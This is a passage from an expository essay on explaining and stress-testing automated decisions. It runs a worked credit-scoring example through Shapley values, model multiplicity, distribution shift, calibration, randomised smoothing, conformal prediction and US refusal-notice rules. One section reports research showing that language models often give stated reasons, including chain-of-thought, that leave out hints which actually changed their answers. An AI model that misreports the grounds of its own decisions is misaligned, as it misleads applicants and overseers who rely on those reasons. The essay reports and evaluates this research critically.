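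*Sum-of-Parts* (2023) reports a different failure, which affects even very simple functions when several factors are correlated. It also proves that attributions to groups of factors can succeed where attributions to single factors fail. A lender that used group attributions would have to accept less specific reasons.

### The dispute over Shapley values

Kumar, Venkatasubramanian and colleagues (2020), in *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures*, argued that repairing the mathematical problems of Shapley values adds further complexity, such as a need for causal reasoning. Marques-Silva and Huang, in *Explainability is Not a Game*, go further and show that a Shapley value can be zero for the only factor that determines a prediction. A two-factor example from Létoffé, Huang and Marques-Silva (2026), in *Towards Rigorous Explainability by Feature Attribution*,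 is small enough to check by hand:

| Factor 1 | Factor 2 | Output |
|---|---|---|
| yes | yes | 1 |
| yes | no | 1 |
| no | yes | 1.5 |
| no | no | −0.5 |

The explanation is for the first row, where factor 1 is "yes" and the output is therefore 1 whatever the value of factor 2. The baseline is the average of all four rows, 0.75. Adding factor 1 first raises the expected output by 0.25, from 0.75 to 1, and adding it after factor 2 lowers the expected output by 0.25, from 1.25 to 1. These effects cancel, so factor 1 gets a score of zero. Factor 2 raises the expected output by 0.5 if added first and by nothing if added second, so it gets the average, 0.25. The arithmetic is right, but anyone who reads these scores as a ranking of what fixed the output at 1 will wrongly put factor 2 above factor 1.

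Marques-Silva and Huang checked how often such problems occur in functions that turn four yes-or-no inputs into a yes-or-no output. They tested every such function except the two constant ones, and more than 99% showed at least one of the problems on their list. But the most extreme problem, where every factor that matters gets a score of zero and every factor that doesn't matter gets a nonzero score, never occurred.

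One objection was that the early examples might be unrepresentative because they used numbered classes or outputs that jump between a few values. *SHAP scores fail pervasively even when Lipschitz succeeds* (2024) gives examples whose outputs change smoothly enough to rule this out. Létoffé and colleagues also quote defenders who say SHAP has contributed to discoveries published in leading journals, and answer that popularity cannot establish rigour. That is true, but a method deserves some credit as a source of leads when other evidence later confirms its suggestions.

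A stronger reply is that the critics ask which factors guarantee an output, while Shapley values divide the difference between the output and a baseline among the factors. Ana's new job, for instance, belongs in an explanation of her score but not in one of her refusal. The lender could compute Shapley values for the decision instead of the score, counting a refusal as 1 and an approval as 0. If the baseline is an applicant with no marks, the late payment and utilisation get one half each and the job gets zero.

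The critics' correction gives the same result for Ana. It keeps Shapley's averaging but counts a set of factors as worth 1 if fixing them guarantees the output and 0 if it doesn't. *Shapley Revisited* (2025) also accepts that SHAP has drawbacks and proposes other measures based on Shapley values. The dispute is therefore largely about which quantity to divide among the factors. This choice still matters because users often read a SHAP ranking as a list of what caused the decision. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* sensibly recommends stating which version the software computes.

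It is less clear how much the correction changes explanations in practice. Létoffé and colleagues compared corrected and ordinary SHAP rankings on 11 datasets and found "essentially no correlation", but their figures are more mixed. On a scale from 0 to 1, the average overlap between the top factors in the two rankings ranged from 0.0 for handwritten digits to 0.84 for a small dataset about iris flowers.

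### Small edits to text

Companies also explain text classifiers, which sort complaints or route staff queries, by highlighting the words that mattered most. In *Robust Explanations for User Trust in Enterprise NLP Systems* (2026), Zhang, Zhao and colleagues at Workday, which sells finance and human resources software, tested how stable these highlights are. Their method removes one word at a time and picks out the word whose removal most reduces the model's confidence in its answer.

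The researchers then edited each text and checked whether the top word changed. The edits included typing errors, deleted or reordered words, synonyms, and translation into German and back. Across 64,800 cases, the top word changed 47% of the time for two older, smaller models, BERT and RoBERTa, and 12.5% of the time for four large language models. The older models' rate was still about 47% among cases where the classification stayed the same. A customer could therefore fix a typing error, get the same result, and see a different reason for it.

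Deleting words changed the top word in 83% of cases for the older models and 20% for the newer ones. Synonyms and translation changed it in only 2% to 3% of cases for both. Some of the changes after deletions may be correct, since an explanation should change when the edit removes the word it was based on.

The newer models' advantage also calls for caution. They are many times larger than BERT, so the comparison can't separate the effects of design and size. Zhang and colleagues also broke ties between equally important words by a fixed rule, such as choosing the leftmost. If removing any single word hardly changes a very confident model's output, many words could tie and the rule could keep picking the same one, which would make the explanation look stable even though it revealed almost nothing.

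### Two accurate models with different reasons

So far the model has stayed the same while the explanation varied. But a lender could often have built a different model that was just as accurate. This is called model multiplicity. Suppose a rival lender has a model that is equally accurate overall. It also starts at 700 points and requires 600. It deducts 30 points for a late payment, 90 for high utilisation and 20 for a new job, with no joint penalty.

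| Applicant's marks | Example lender | Rival lender |
|---|---|---|
| Late payment, high utilisation, new job (Ana) | 560, refuse | 560, refuse |
| High utilisation, new job | 650, approve | 590, refuse |
| Late payment, new job | 640, approve | 650, approve |

Ana scores 560 at both lenders. When she is compared with an applicant with no marks, the example lender attributes 65 points of the difference to the late payment and 55 to utilisation, so it names the late payment first. The rival attributes 90 to utilisation and 30 to the late payment, so it names utilisation first. Both explanations are completely faithful to the lenders' models, but neither shows that the evidence about borrowers required that order.

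The two lenders make the same decision for seven of the eight profiles and differ only on applicants with high utilisation and a new job. The example lender approves all of these applicants, and the rival refuses them all. If exactly half would repay, the two lenders would be equally accurate, because each would be right about a different half. The data then couldn't show which policy is better, but the choice would still determine whether these people get a loan. Whether that arbitrary difference wrongs them is a separate moral question.

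It also affects what Ana can do. If the late payment on her file belongs to somebody else, correcting it still leaves her with high utilisation and a new job. The example lender would then approve her, but the rival would still refuse her. Paying down her card would get her approved at both.

A single lender can produce the same variety by retraining its own model. Bilodeau and colleagues got ten networks of similar accuracy from each dataset just by changing the random starting point. *Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP* (2026) lists model training as one of three sources of variation in SHAP explanations, alongside random sampling of factor combinations and of the background cases that fill in missing values. A lender could measure the variation from sampling by rerunning the explanation on the same model. To measure the variation from training, it would have to build several equally accurate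 models and count how many applicants get a different decision or a different main reason. It should report the two figures separately, because more sampling can reduce only the variation from sampling.

### Language models that state their own reasons

When asked why it flagged a complaint or ranked one résumé above another, a language model will write a fluent explanation. It generates this explanation as it generates any other text, so nothing guarantees that the explanation describes what produced the decision. The same is true of the step-by-step working, or chain of thought, that many models write before they answer.

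Researchers check a model's stated reasons by asking it the same question twice, once normally and once with a hint towards a particular answer, such as a remark that a professor favours option B. If the model switches to B, the hint probably caused the switch, and the researchers look at whether the stated reasoning mentions it. Because they know what they changed, they have a partial answer key for judging the explanation.

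Turpin and colleagues ran an early version of the test on GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0 in *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2023). In one variant, the correct option in every worked example was (A). The models then chose (A) more often on new questions and gave reasons that didn't mention the pattern. Across the variants, accuracy fell by as much as 36 percentage points.

In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Anthropic repeated the idea with models that write out long reasoning before they answer. When a hint had changed the answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 39%. Developers have since replaced all of these models, so the percentages don't describe the systems that companies use at the end of 2026.

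*Lie to Me* (2026) and *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) examine open-weight reasoning models, which anyone can download and run. The second finds that a model's written reasoning and its final answer can differ in how faithful they are. This matters for anyone who sees only the answer, as a rejected applicant normally would. Results for open-weight models may not carry over to the leading commercial ones. *Measuring Faithfulness Depends on How You Measure* (2026) also reports that measured faithfulness rates vary with the classifier used to judge whether the reasoning acknowledges the cue. A company therefore needs to test the model and version it uses.

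The evaluation group METR argued in 2025 that a chain of thought can be highly informative even when it fails such tests. A model can follow a simple hint without writing anything down, but it may have to work through the important steps of a hard problem in text. This is a good reason to read the chain of thought when looking for errors or misconduct. It is a weaker reason to rely on it for the explanation in a refusal letter, because a model may not need written steps to react to an applicant's name or postcode.

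Passing the test is also weaker evidence than failing it, because a model that mentions every planted hint could still omit an influence that nobody thought to plant. Developers are looking for broader checks. For example, *Verbalising Model's Computation for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness Detection* (2026) tries to detect unfaithful reasoning by putting the model's computation into words. In the meantime, a lender can submit the same application with only the postcode changed. If the decision changes and the stated reasons don't mention the postcode, the reasons are unfaithful.

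### When an approximation is good enough

An approximate explanation can serve a limited purpose if the institution measures its error and discloses it. The two LIME explanations of Ana's score, the narrow one fitted to the profiles nearest hers and the wide one to all eight, show what to measure:

| Version | Simple model | Error for Ana | Largest error | Average error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Narrow | 750 − 90L − 80U − 20J | 0 | 50 | 12.5 |
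| Wide | 712.5 − 65L − 55U − 20J | 12.5 | 12.5 | 12.5 |

Both versions reproduce all eight of the lender's decisions and have the same average error. The narrow one is exact for Ana but 50 points too high for applicants with neither a late payment nor high utilisation, while the wide one is off by 12.5 points for everyone. If the lender disclosed only the average, Ana couldn't tell how accurate the explanation was for her. The lender can measure the error around each person's own case, which partly answers Rudin's objection that readers can't tell in which cases an explanation is wrong. With hundreds of inputs, it would have to estimate that error from a sample.

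The acceptable amount of error in an explanation depends on its use. A developer looking for mistakes can tolerate a lot, because a false lead wastes only the time it takes to check. *Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* treats explanations this way, as signals to use alongside other debugging and validation. An explanation in a refusal letter needs to be more accurate, since the applicant may spend months acting on it and usually can't check it. The EU Court also requires an account of the procedure the company actually applied, which an approximation with an undisclosed error probably wouldn't provide.

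Measuring error also depends on good faith, because people can manipulate explanations to conceal discrimination, as Popoola and Sheppard (2026) report in *Fairness of Explanations in Artificial Intelligence (AI)*. They conclude that post-hoc explanations cannot certify that a model is fair, so a regulator investigating discrimination should ask to test the model itself.

Even an accurately reported error figure measures only how closely the approximation matches the model's outputs. The approximation and the model could still rely on different factors, as in Rudin's ProPublica example. A lender that wants to tell an applicant which factor caused the refusal therefore has to change that factor and run the real model again.

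## Robustness and how it is tested

Suppose Ana's card utilisation is 79%, but the credit bureau records it as 81%. The example lender's formula then gives her 560 points instead of 640, and she loses the loan over a two-percentage-point error. A faithful explanation would name her utilisation but would not show how close she had been to passing.

Models can fail to be robust in at least four ways, and passing a test for one is little evidence of robustness in the others. The example lender's formula always gives the same file the same score, but it is fragile around 80% utilisation.

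| Property | What should hold | Test | Main remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Performance under shift | The model still predicts well for new periods, places and groups | Later cases, other sites, separate results for subgroups | Monitoring, recalibration, rebuilding |
| Steadiness | Small irrelevant changes leave the decision alone | Try the allowed changes and record the worst result | Smoother rules, human review near the cut-off |
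| Resistance to adaptation | A score keeps its meaning when people respond to it | Follow people who recently changed an input | Inputs that are costly to manipulate |
| Repeatability | The same file gets the same answer | Run one file many times | Fixed versions and random settings |

### Testing for distribution shift

*Benchmarking Distribution Shift in Tabular Data with TableShift* (Gardner, Popović and Schmidt, 2023) distinguishes three kinds of shift. The inputs can change, for instance when more applicants have high credit utilisation. The overall rate of the outcome can change, as when the default rate rises. The relationship between inputs and outcome can also change, so that borrowers with a given record default more often than they used to. Real shifts usually combine all three.

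Developers often test a model on a random sample of the cases they collected, which come from the same years and places as the training data. Whether this is a good test depends on how the model will be used. *Beyond IID* (2026) gives the example of two people with the same transaction records. One wants to find fraud among past transactions, so a random sample is a good test. The other wants to block fraud in new transactions, and should train on earlier records and test on later ones, because a random sample would make the model look better than it is.

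The example lender is in the second position. It could fit its formula to loans from 2020 to 2022 and test it on loans from 2023. If it plans to open in a new region, it should also hold back all the loans from one existing region for testing. Hospitals need the same kind of test, as the sepsis tool's poor results at an outside site showed. Both lenders and hospitals should report results separately for each subgroup, because a model can work badly for one group even when its average result is good.

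TableShift was an early large benchmark of this kind for tabular data, with 15 yes-or-no prediction tasks and 19 methods. Gardner and colleagues measured the shift gap:

shift gap = accuracy on the new group − accuracy on the familiar group

A tuned boosted-tree model's performance on a home-equity credit repayment task fell by 22.6 percentage points when it was tested on borrowers with a different level of externally estimated risk. It fell by 5.9 points on hospital readmissions when patients came from a different admission source, and by 1.3 points on income prediction in a new region. The researchers kept only tasks with a statistically significant performance gap, so these figures show how large the drop can be but don't estimate its typical size.

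Loza, Chushig-Muzo and colleagues (2026), in *Empirical Evaluation of Out-Of-Distribution Performance of Tabular Foundation Models*, tested nine pretrained tabular models on three of the same tasks, including the credit one. Their gaps look much smaller, from 0.003 to 0.060, but they measured AUC, which, unlike accuracy, does not depend on the cut-off. If default rates rise for all borrowers, a model may still rank them well but approve too many at its old cut-off. The two studies used different models, so the comparison is loose, but I expect the choice of measure explains much of the difference.

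Loza and colleagues also write that every model got worse under shift, although their results include a few slight improvements. The familiar credit test set had only 278 cases, so small differences on it mean little.

*Beyond IID* compares 11 models on 142 datasets, testing them on randomly selected data, later periods or unseen groups, depending on each dataset's purpose. The pretrained models did well on datasets of up to 100,000 rows, but tuned older methods beat them on larger datasets and on unseen groups. Once the researchers accounted for dataset size, the pretrained models were not at a significant disadvantage on later periods. Several of the researchers work for Prior Labs, which develops such models, so the unfavourable findings are unlikely to reflect bias against pretrained models. A lender considering these models because of their lead in credit scoring should still test them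 on an unseen region or branch.

### The population stability index

A lender that waits two years to see who defaults will find out about a shift too late. Banks therefore compare the mix of current applicants with the mix the model was built on, usually with the population stability index (PSI):

PSI = Σ (pⱼ − qⱼ) × ln(pⱼ / qⱼ)

Here qⱼ is the share of the original population in group j, and pⱼ is the share now. Suppose half of the example lender's applicants had utilisation above 80% when it built the formula, and 70% do today. The high-utilisation group contributes 0.2 × ln(0.7/0.5), or 0.067. The other group contributes −0.2 × ln(0.3/0.5), or 0.102. The index is about 0.17.

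By the usual rule of thumb, a population stability index below 0.10 needs no action, a value between 0.10 and 0.25 calls for investigation, and a higher one may mean rebuilding the model. Potgieter, van Zyl and colleagues (2023), in *The Population Resemblance Statistic*, trace these cut-offs to an example that Lewis gave in 1994. The cut-offs do not vary with sample size. In simulations with 50 applicants, ten groups and no change in the population, the index reached 0.25 about 24% of the time. With 200 applicants it almost never did. The index can also miss real shifts. In *A proposed simulation technique for population stability testing in credit risk scorecards* (2022), a shift designed to produce an index of about 0.25 gave a value below that cut-off in 27.5% of simulated samples.

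Even with a precise index, the lender would not know whether its predictions had got worse. Du Pisanie, Budde and colleagues (2023) stress in *A critical review of existing and new population stability testing procedures* that such measures detect changes in the applicants, not the effect of those changes on predicted defaults. They describe a new credit provider that checks every potential customer's file. Each check adds an enquiry to the file, so a scorecard that penalises enquiries rates everyone as riskier, although nobody's risk has changed.

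The example lender's index of 0.17 could also be harmless. If borrowers with each profile default as often as before, each score still corresponds to the same default rate. But in a recession, the default rate for every profile might double while the mix of applicants stayed the same. The index would then be zero even though the lender was losing money.

### Calibration

A model is calibrated if its predicted probabilities match how often the outcomes occur. Du Pisanie and colleagues give the example of a business that takes on 100 customers with an average predicted default risk of 5%. It should expect about five defaults. Seven could easily be due to chance, but twelve would suggest that the model understates risk.

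A correct total can still conceal errors that cancel out. Suppose a model predicts a 2% risk for 500 borrowers and an 8% risk for another 500, and 5% of each group default. The model predicted the right total of 50 defaults but was wrong about both groups. Developers therefore sort predictions into bands and compute the expected calibration error:

ECE = Σ (n_b / n) × |observed rate in band b − average prediction in band b|

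Here n_b is the number of cases in band b, and n is the total. Both bands in the example are off by three percentage points, so the error is 0.03.

A model can rank applicants well and still be poorly calibrated. Halving every predicted probability would not change the order of applicants or the AUC, but the lender would then expect only half its actual losses. TabPFN-3, the best model at ranking borrowers in the credit comparison, had a milder version of this problem. The usual remedy is recalibration, which fits a second, simple model to adjust the first model's outputs to match observed frequencies. This works only as long as new cases resemble those used to fit the second model.

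Eniolade (2026), in *Calibration, Uncertainty Communication, and Deployment Readiness in CKD Risk Prediction*, shows how badly models can fail on patients from a different hospital. Eniolade built five models of chronic kidney disease from the records of 400 patients at a hospital in India. On held-back patients, all five had a perfect AUC of 1.00, and the best version of each had a calibration error of at most 0.022. On 97 patients from a Boston hospital, the AUC fell to between 0.48 and 0.58, about as good as guessing, and the calibration error rose to between 0.68 and 0.76.

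The test was deliberately harsh. The share of patients with the disease was 62.5% in the Indian data but 23.7% in Boston. Seven of the 24 inputs were also missing in Boston, so Eniolade filled them with typical values from the Indian data. The results therefore don't show how a carefully transferred model would perform. But nothing in the figures from the original hospital indicated the problem.

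### Telling harmful shift from harmless shift

Nguyen, Bergström and colleagues (2026), in *When to Trust a PFN*, propose an alarm for pretrained tabular models that needs no outcomes for the new cases. The method briefly retrains the last part of the model to stay right on some old cases with known outcomes while contradicting its original predictions on the new batch. These aims conflict when the new cases resemble the old ones, so errors on the old cases stay high. Those errors fall when the new cases are very different, because the model can then meet both aims.

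The user first repeats the procedure on familiar batches to learn the normal range, and then treats an unusually low error as an alarm. With K familiar batches and a chosen false-alarm rate α, the true rate is at most

α + 1/(K + 1)

so 99 batches and a 5% target give at most 6%. Across 14 datasets, the alarm matched or beat 15 alternatives on harmful shifts and was better at ignoring harmless ones. The theory behind it is weaker than those results. The proof that it detects shift covers only extreme cases, and its main condition failed on all ten datasets where the researchers checked it. The false-alarm limit also requires settings fixed in advance, whereas the main comparison tuned them with the help of known shifted data.

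An alarm based only on application data cannot detect a recession that leaves the applications unchanged. To detect such a recession, the lender needs repayment records, and missed first payments would give an earlier signal than two-year defaults.

A lender that finds a harmful shift has no reliable automatic way to correct it. Nguyen and colleagues tried a pretrained model designed to cope with drift, but it did not close the gap and made results worse on three datasets. According to *Feature-aware Modulation for Learning from Temporal Tabular Data* (2025), methods that adapt a model to a new population typically need data from that population in advance. The sensible response is often to collect recent outcomes and rebuild the model.

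### Steadiness under small changes

To test steadiness, somebody first has to list the changes that should not matter. The worst-case loss is then

max over δ in Δ: loss(f(x + δ), y)

where x is the file, y is the correct outcome, f is the model, and Δ is the set of allowed changes. If the example lender decides that a two-point error in utilisation should not matter, the worst case for Ana at 79% is a refusal. Researchers test hiring tools in a similar way, by altering details on a résumé that have nothing to do with the job.

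The lender could make its formula less abrupt by phasing in the utilisation penalty between 70% and 90%, so that U rises gradually from 0 to 1. At 79%, U would be 0.45 and Ana would score 604, while at 81%, U would be 0.55 and she would score 596. The recording error would then lower her score by 8 points instead of 80, but she would still lose the loan, because the pass mark is itself a sharp cutoff. Any rule that turns a continuous score into a yes or no has such a cutoff. The lender could have a person check the files of applicants who score between 590 and 610, which would include Ana's file at either score.

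For black-box models, developers often search for small changes to the input that cause errors, then add the altered inputs to the training data. In *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019) point out that stronger attacks later defeated many defences of this general kind. When a search finds no harmful changes, a different method of attack may still find some.

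### Randomised smoothing

Cohen and colleagues offer a guarantee instead. Their method makes many copies of an input, adds random noise to each, runs the model on all of them, and returns the commonest answer. That answer cannot change as long as the input moves by less than

R = (σ / 2) × [Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B)]

where σ is the amount of noise, p_A is the probability of the commonest answer among the noisy copies, and p_B is the probability of the runner-up. Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a position on the standard bell curve. With noise of 0.5 and probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1, the positions are 1.28 and −1.28, and R is about 0.64.

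The formula holds for any model, however complicated. In practice the developer has to estimate the two probabilities from a finite number of runs, so the guarantee has a small chance of being wrong. The guarantee is also only that the answer will stay the same within the radius, so if the most common answer is wrong, the method will give that same wrong answer throughout the radius.

A radius of 0.64 has a reasonably clear meaning for an image, where it limits the total change in pixel values, but it is much harder to interpret for a loan file. If a lender measures every input in standard deviations, and one standard deviation is 25 percentage points of utilisation or $20,000 of income, the radius covers a change of 16 points in utilisation or $12,800 in income. Changes that large may be real differences in risk, which should affect the model's output. A late payment either happened or didn't,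 so the distance between yes and no has no natural size.

*An Overview and Prospective Outlook on Robust Training and Certification* (2022) describes versions of smoothing that allow a different distance for each input. A lender could use them to tolerate a change of two points in utilisation and none in late payments, but would still have to choose those distances. When there are few inputs, listing the plausible errors and running the model on every combination is simpler. If three inputs can each be slightly too high, slightly too low or correct, there are only 27 combinations.

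### People who adapt to the model

Recording errors are accidental, but applicants can also change their files on purpose. Suppose a lender considers 200 applicants with a late payment and approves only those with low credit utilisation. Of the 100 with low utilisation, 5 would default; of the 100 with high utilisation, 15 would. Now 40 people in the second group borrow from relatives to pay off their cards the week before applying, without becoming less likely to default. The lender approves 140 people instead of 100 and can expect 11 defaults. The default rate among those it approves rises from 5% to 7.9%, although its formula has not changed.

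Not every such change is manipulation. If Ana pays down her card out of savings and keeps it down, she may have become a safer borrower, and she has done what the lender's letter suggested. To tell real improvement from manipulation, the lender can compare borrowers who recently cut their utilisation with borrowers who have had low utilisation for years. If the first group defaults much more often, low utilisation has become a less reliable sign of low risk.

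Hiding the formula is one possible defence, but it would deprive honest applicants of advice and make errors harder to contest. Using average utilisation over six months would usually be better, because a one-week loan from a relative would barely change it. However, someone who has really paid off a card would have to wait months for the score to reflect it.

### The same case run twice

The example lender's formula always gives the same result for the same inputs. Language models often give different results, because they usually choose words partly at random and because a supplier may update the model between runs. With a pretrained tabular model, adding last month's loans to the examples it works from could change a score even though neither the applicant nor the model has changed.

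A test may need dozens of runs to detect inconsistent answers. If a model gives the wrong answer on 5% of runs, 20 runs of the same file have a 36% chance of showing no disagreement. It takes 59 runs to bring that chance below 5%. The lender can keep the model version, random settings and any supporting data the same across runs, and store them with the decision so that a reviewer can reproduce it.

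Fixing a language model's random settings makes its answer repeatable but no less arbitrary. If the model would refuse an applicant on 40% of runs, saving only the first answer hides how close the case was. It would be fairer to run the application many times and refer mixed results to a person. Randomised smoothing has a similar weakness in close cases, because it takes a vote among copies of the input with random noise added, and a second vote could go the other way.

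### Conformal prediction

Conformal prediction expresses a model's uncertainty as a set of possible answers. *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification* (Angelopoulos and Bates, 2021) explains how to make these sets contain the right answer at a chosen rate, called the coverage, regardless of the model.

Suppose a lender holds back 99 past loans with known outcomes and wants 90% coverage. For each loan, it computes 1 minus the probability that the model gave to what actually happened, so a high number means a bad prediction. It sorts the 99 numbers and takes the one in position

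⌈(n + 1) × (1 − α)⌉ = ⌈100 × 0.9⌉ = 90

where n is the number of loans, α is the accepted error rate, and the brackets mean rounding up. If the 90th smallest number is 0.6, the set for a new applicant includes every outcome to which the model gives a probability of at least 0.4. An applicant with a 30% predicted risk of default gets the single answer "repay". An applicant with a 45% risk gets both "repay" and "default", which means that the model cannot decide.

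The method works because a new loan from the same population is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the ranking. In 90 of those places, its number is no higher than the 90th smallest, so the set contains the true outcome. Coverage is therefore at least 90% on average, but it can be higher or lower for any particular set of held-back loans. Angelopoulos and Bates suggest using about 1,000 loans, which typically keeps coverage between 88% and 92%.

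The reasoning requires the new case to come from the same population as the old ones. The example lender knows the outcomes only of loans it approved, so its guarantee would not extend to people like Ana, whom it always refuses. In Eniolade's kidney study, the target coverage was 90%, but actual coverage fell from 80–98% at the original hospital to 21–25% in Boston.

The coverage guarantee also does not apply to each person or group separately. Angelopoulos and Bates describe a population in which 90% of people belong to group A and 10% to group B. A method that is always right about A and always wrong about B has exactly 90% coverage. Guaranteeing coverage for every individual is impossible in general without further assumptions, but a developer can guarantee it for chosen groups by computing a separate threshold for each.

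In *Missingness-Aware Conformal Prediction Under Cross-Hospital Distribution Shift*, You, Ou and colleagues (2026) tried this on predictions of death in intensive care. They grouped patients by whether staff had recorded a particular measurement. With one threshold for all patients, coverage in the worse-served group missed the 90% target by 2.9 to 8.3 percentage points on average, depending on the data and model. Using a separate threshold for each group reduced the miss to between 1.7 and 5.2 points.

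Much of that improvement disappeared when they looked at individual hospitals. In the data from 82 hospitals, the gain shrank for all three models and became a slight loss for one. One reason is that errors cancel out when researchers pool the results. If coverage is 95% at one hospital and 85% at another of the same size, the pooled figure meets a 90% target even though the second hospital falls short. A hospital that buys a model with a coverage guarantee should therefore check the coverage on its own patients.

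### Passing the case to a person

A model can abstain by referring a case to a person instead of deciding it. With conformal prediction, a natural rule is to accept the model's answer when the prediction set contains one outcome and refer the case when it contains both or neither. The lender must pay for the reviews, and referred applicants wait longer. If the model is unsure more often about people with short credit histories, they will bear most of the delay. Referral adds little except time unless the reviewer has information that the model lacked.

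Abstention fails when a model is confidently wrong. In Boston, Eniolade's logistic regression gave a single answer for all 97 patients, so this rule would have referred nobody. Its answers were right for 23.7% of them, exactly the share who had kidney disease, which suggests that it diagnosed the disease in every patient. The boosted-tree model did better. It returned an empty set for about 53% of patients, whom the rule would have referred to a doctor, but it was right about fewer than half of the rest. A hospital therefore needs a separate check for shift before it relies on a model to flag the cases it is likely to get wrong.

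### Does robustness cost accuracy?

In randomised smoothing, adding more noise can protect a model against larger changes to its input, but it also obscures details the model needs. On ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, Cohen and colleagues' smoothed models classified 67% of ordinary images correctly with noise of 0.25, 57% with noise of 0.5 and 44% with noise of 1.0.

In the TableShift tests of distribution shift, models that were more accurate on familiar groups also tended to be more accurate on new ones, with a correlation of 0.81. Methods designed for robustness narrowed the shift gap, the difference between these two accuracies, by lowering accuracy on familiar groups rather than raising it on new ones. For example, a model that is 78% accurate on familiar borrowers and 75% on new ones has a gap of 3 points, while one that is 85% and 75% accurate has a gap of 10,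 but the first model is no more accurate for either group. Reports of a shift gap should therefore include both accuracy figures.

A model can also pass every stability test and still be useless. A credit model that refused every applicant would give the same answer every time, regardless of small errors in the data or attempts to manipulate it. The pneumonia model that treated asthma as protective could have been just as stable, and a hospital that tested only whether its output stayed the same would not have found the mistake.

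### Who sets the thresholds

Neither Article 15 of the AI Act nor US bank guidance sets thresholds for robustness. The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), issued jointly with two other agencies in April, recommends comparing predictions with outcomes and monitoring models in use. It lists testing on later periods as a possible check, but leaves performance thresholds to each bank. The guidance is not enforceable, and a bank will not face supervisory criticism solely for ignoring it, although regulators can still act against unsafe practices or breaches of law.

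The guidance is aimed mainly at banks with more than $30 billion in assets. It excludes generative AI, including the language models whose repeatability is most doubtful. It also excludes simple arithmetic with no statistical theory behind it, which might include the example lender's formula if a committee chose the deductions.

The numbers commonly used in robustness tests have little official standing. The stability index's cut-offs come from Lewis's example, and the developer chooses the 90% coverage level in conformal prediction. Eniolade set thresholds for the kidney models before the analysis, including an AUC of at least 0.85 and a calibration error of at most 0.10 on the outside patients. The models scored between 2 and 4 points out of 16, including 2 points given automatically for publishing the code. Another researcher could defend different thresholds, but setting them in advance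 kept Eniolade from relaxing them after seeing the results. A regulator could require lenders and hospitals to set thresholds in advance without choosing one number for every model.

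## Credit: specific reasons for a refusal

American lenders had to explain refusals decades before black-box models became common. The Equal Credit Opportunity Act of 1974 bans discrimination in lending, and a 1976 amendment entitles refused applicants to a statement of reasons. The details are in section 1002.9 of Regulation B, which the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) now administers. The duty applies to any "adverse action", which includes refusing a loan, closing an account or worsening its terms. The lender must notify the applicant within 30 days of receiving a complete application, and must either give its reasons or tell the applicant how to get them.

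### What counts as a reason

The lender must give the specific, principal reasons for a refusal. CFPB's *Comment for 1002.9*, the official commentary on the section, also requires the reasons to "accurately describe the factors actually considered or scored". If the example lender told Ana that her income was too low, it would break this rule, because its formula doesn't use income. If the formula also scored the age of her car, the lender would have to say "age of automobile", even if she couldn't see how that related to repaying a loan.

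The lender does not have to say how or why a factor counted against the applicant. It may write "length of residence" without adding that the period was too short. A lawful reason can therefore be just the name of an input. Ana could read "card utilisation" without learning that the penalty starts above 80%, or how many points she lost. According to the comments, there is no maximum number of reasons, but more than four are unlikely to help.

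When a lender uses both a score and a human review, the reasons must come from the stage that the applicant failed. If the example lender sent applicants with scores between 590 and 610 to a loan officer, the notice to anyone the officer refused would need reasons from both the score and the officer's review. A separate law, the Fair Credit Reporting Act, requires lenders to disclose a credit score they used and the key factors that lowered it, but the CFPB says in its comments that this list does not replace the reasons for the refusal.

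### Two comparisons, two notices

The comments describe two acceptable ways to choose the principal reasons from a scoring system. The lender can look for the factors on which the applicant scored furthest below the average of people who only just passed, or furthest below the average of all applicants. A Shapley attribution also depends on the choice of comparison group, or baseline. Under the comments, a lender can also use any other method whose results are substantially similar to those of either method.

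Suppose the example lender has equal numbers of applicants with each of the eight profiles, and treats those scoring 640 or 650 as having just passed. Ana lost 40 points for her late payment. Half of the people who just passed also lost 40, so their average loss was 20 and she is 20 points below their average. On utilisation, she is 15 points below their average. She is level with them on job tenure because they are all new in their jobs too.

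The remaining 50 points are a penalty for having a late payment and high utilisation together. Both methods rely on each factor having its own score, so the lender has to decide how to allocate the penalty between the two. There is no guidance in the comments on how to do this.

| How the lender counts the 50 points | Ana's shortfall against people who just passed | Ana's shortfall against all applicants |
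|---|---|---|
| As a separate factor | Combination 50, late payment 20, utilisation 15, job 0 | Combination 37.5, late payment 20, utilisation 15, job 10 |
| With the late payment | Late payment 70, utilisation 15, job 0 | Late payment 57.5, utilisation 15, job 10 |
| With utilisation | Utilisation 65, late payment 20, job 0 | Utilisation 52.5, late payment 20, job 10 |
| Half with each | Late payment 45, utilisation 40, job 0 | Late payment 38.75, utilisation 33.75, job 10 |

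If the lender splits the penalty evenly and compares Ana with people who just passed, her notice could read: "Principal reasons for our decision: late payment in the past year; card utilisation." If it compares her with all applicants instead, the notice could add "length of employment". The longer notice would suggest that changing jobs had hurt her application, even though she would not have got the loan if she had been in her job longer.

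The comments also don't define "slightly above" the pass mark, which leaves the comparison with people who just passed unclear. The leading reason would change if the example lender widened the group by 10 points to include applicants who scored 660. Ana's shortfall would then fall to 13.3 points on the late payment and rise to 20 on utilisation, before counting the joint penalty.

These choices don't matter much to Ana, since any sensible notice would name both the late payment and the utilisation. They matter more when a model has hundreds of factors and the notice has room for four, because they then determine which factors the applicant hears about.

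The best notice for Ana would say "late payment in the past year combined with card utilisation above 80%". She would have passed with 610 without the joint penalty, and the CFPB's comments forbid leaving out any principal reason, so there is a good argument that the lender has to disclose the combination. The case would be clearer if the lender replaced its formula with the one-line rule that refuses everyone with both marks, because the comments require a lender to disclose the specific factor behind an automatic denial. The formula and the rule would make identical decisions, but a lender using the formula has more room to leave out the deciding reason.

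### The withdrawn circulars

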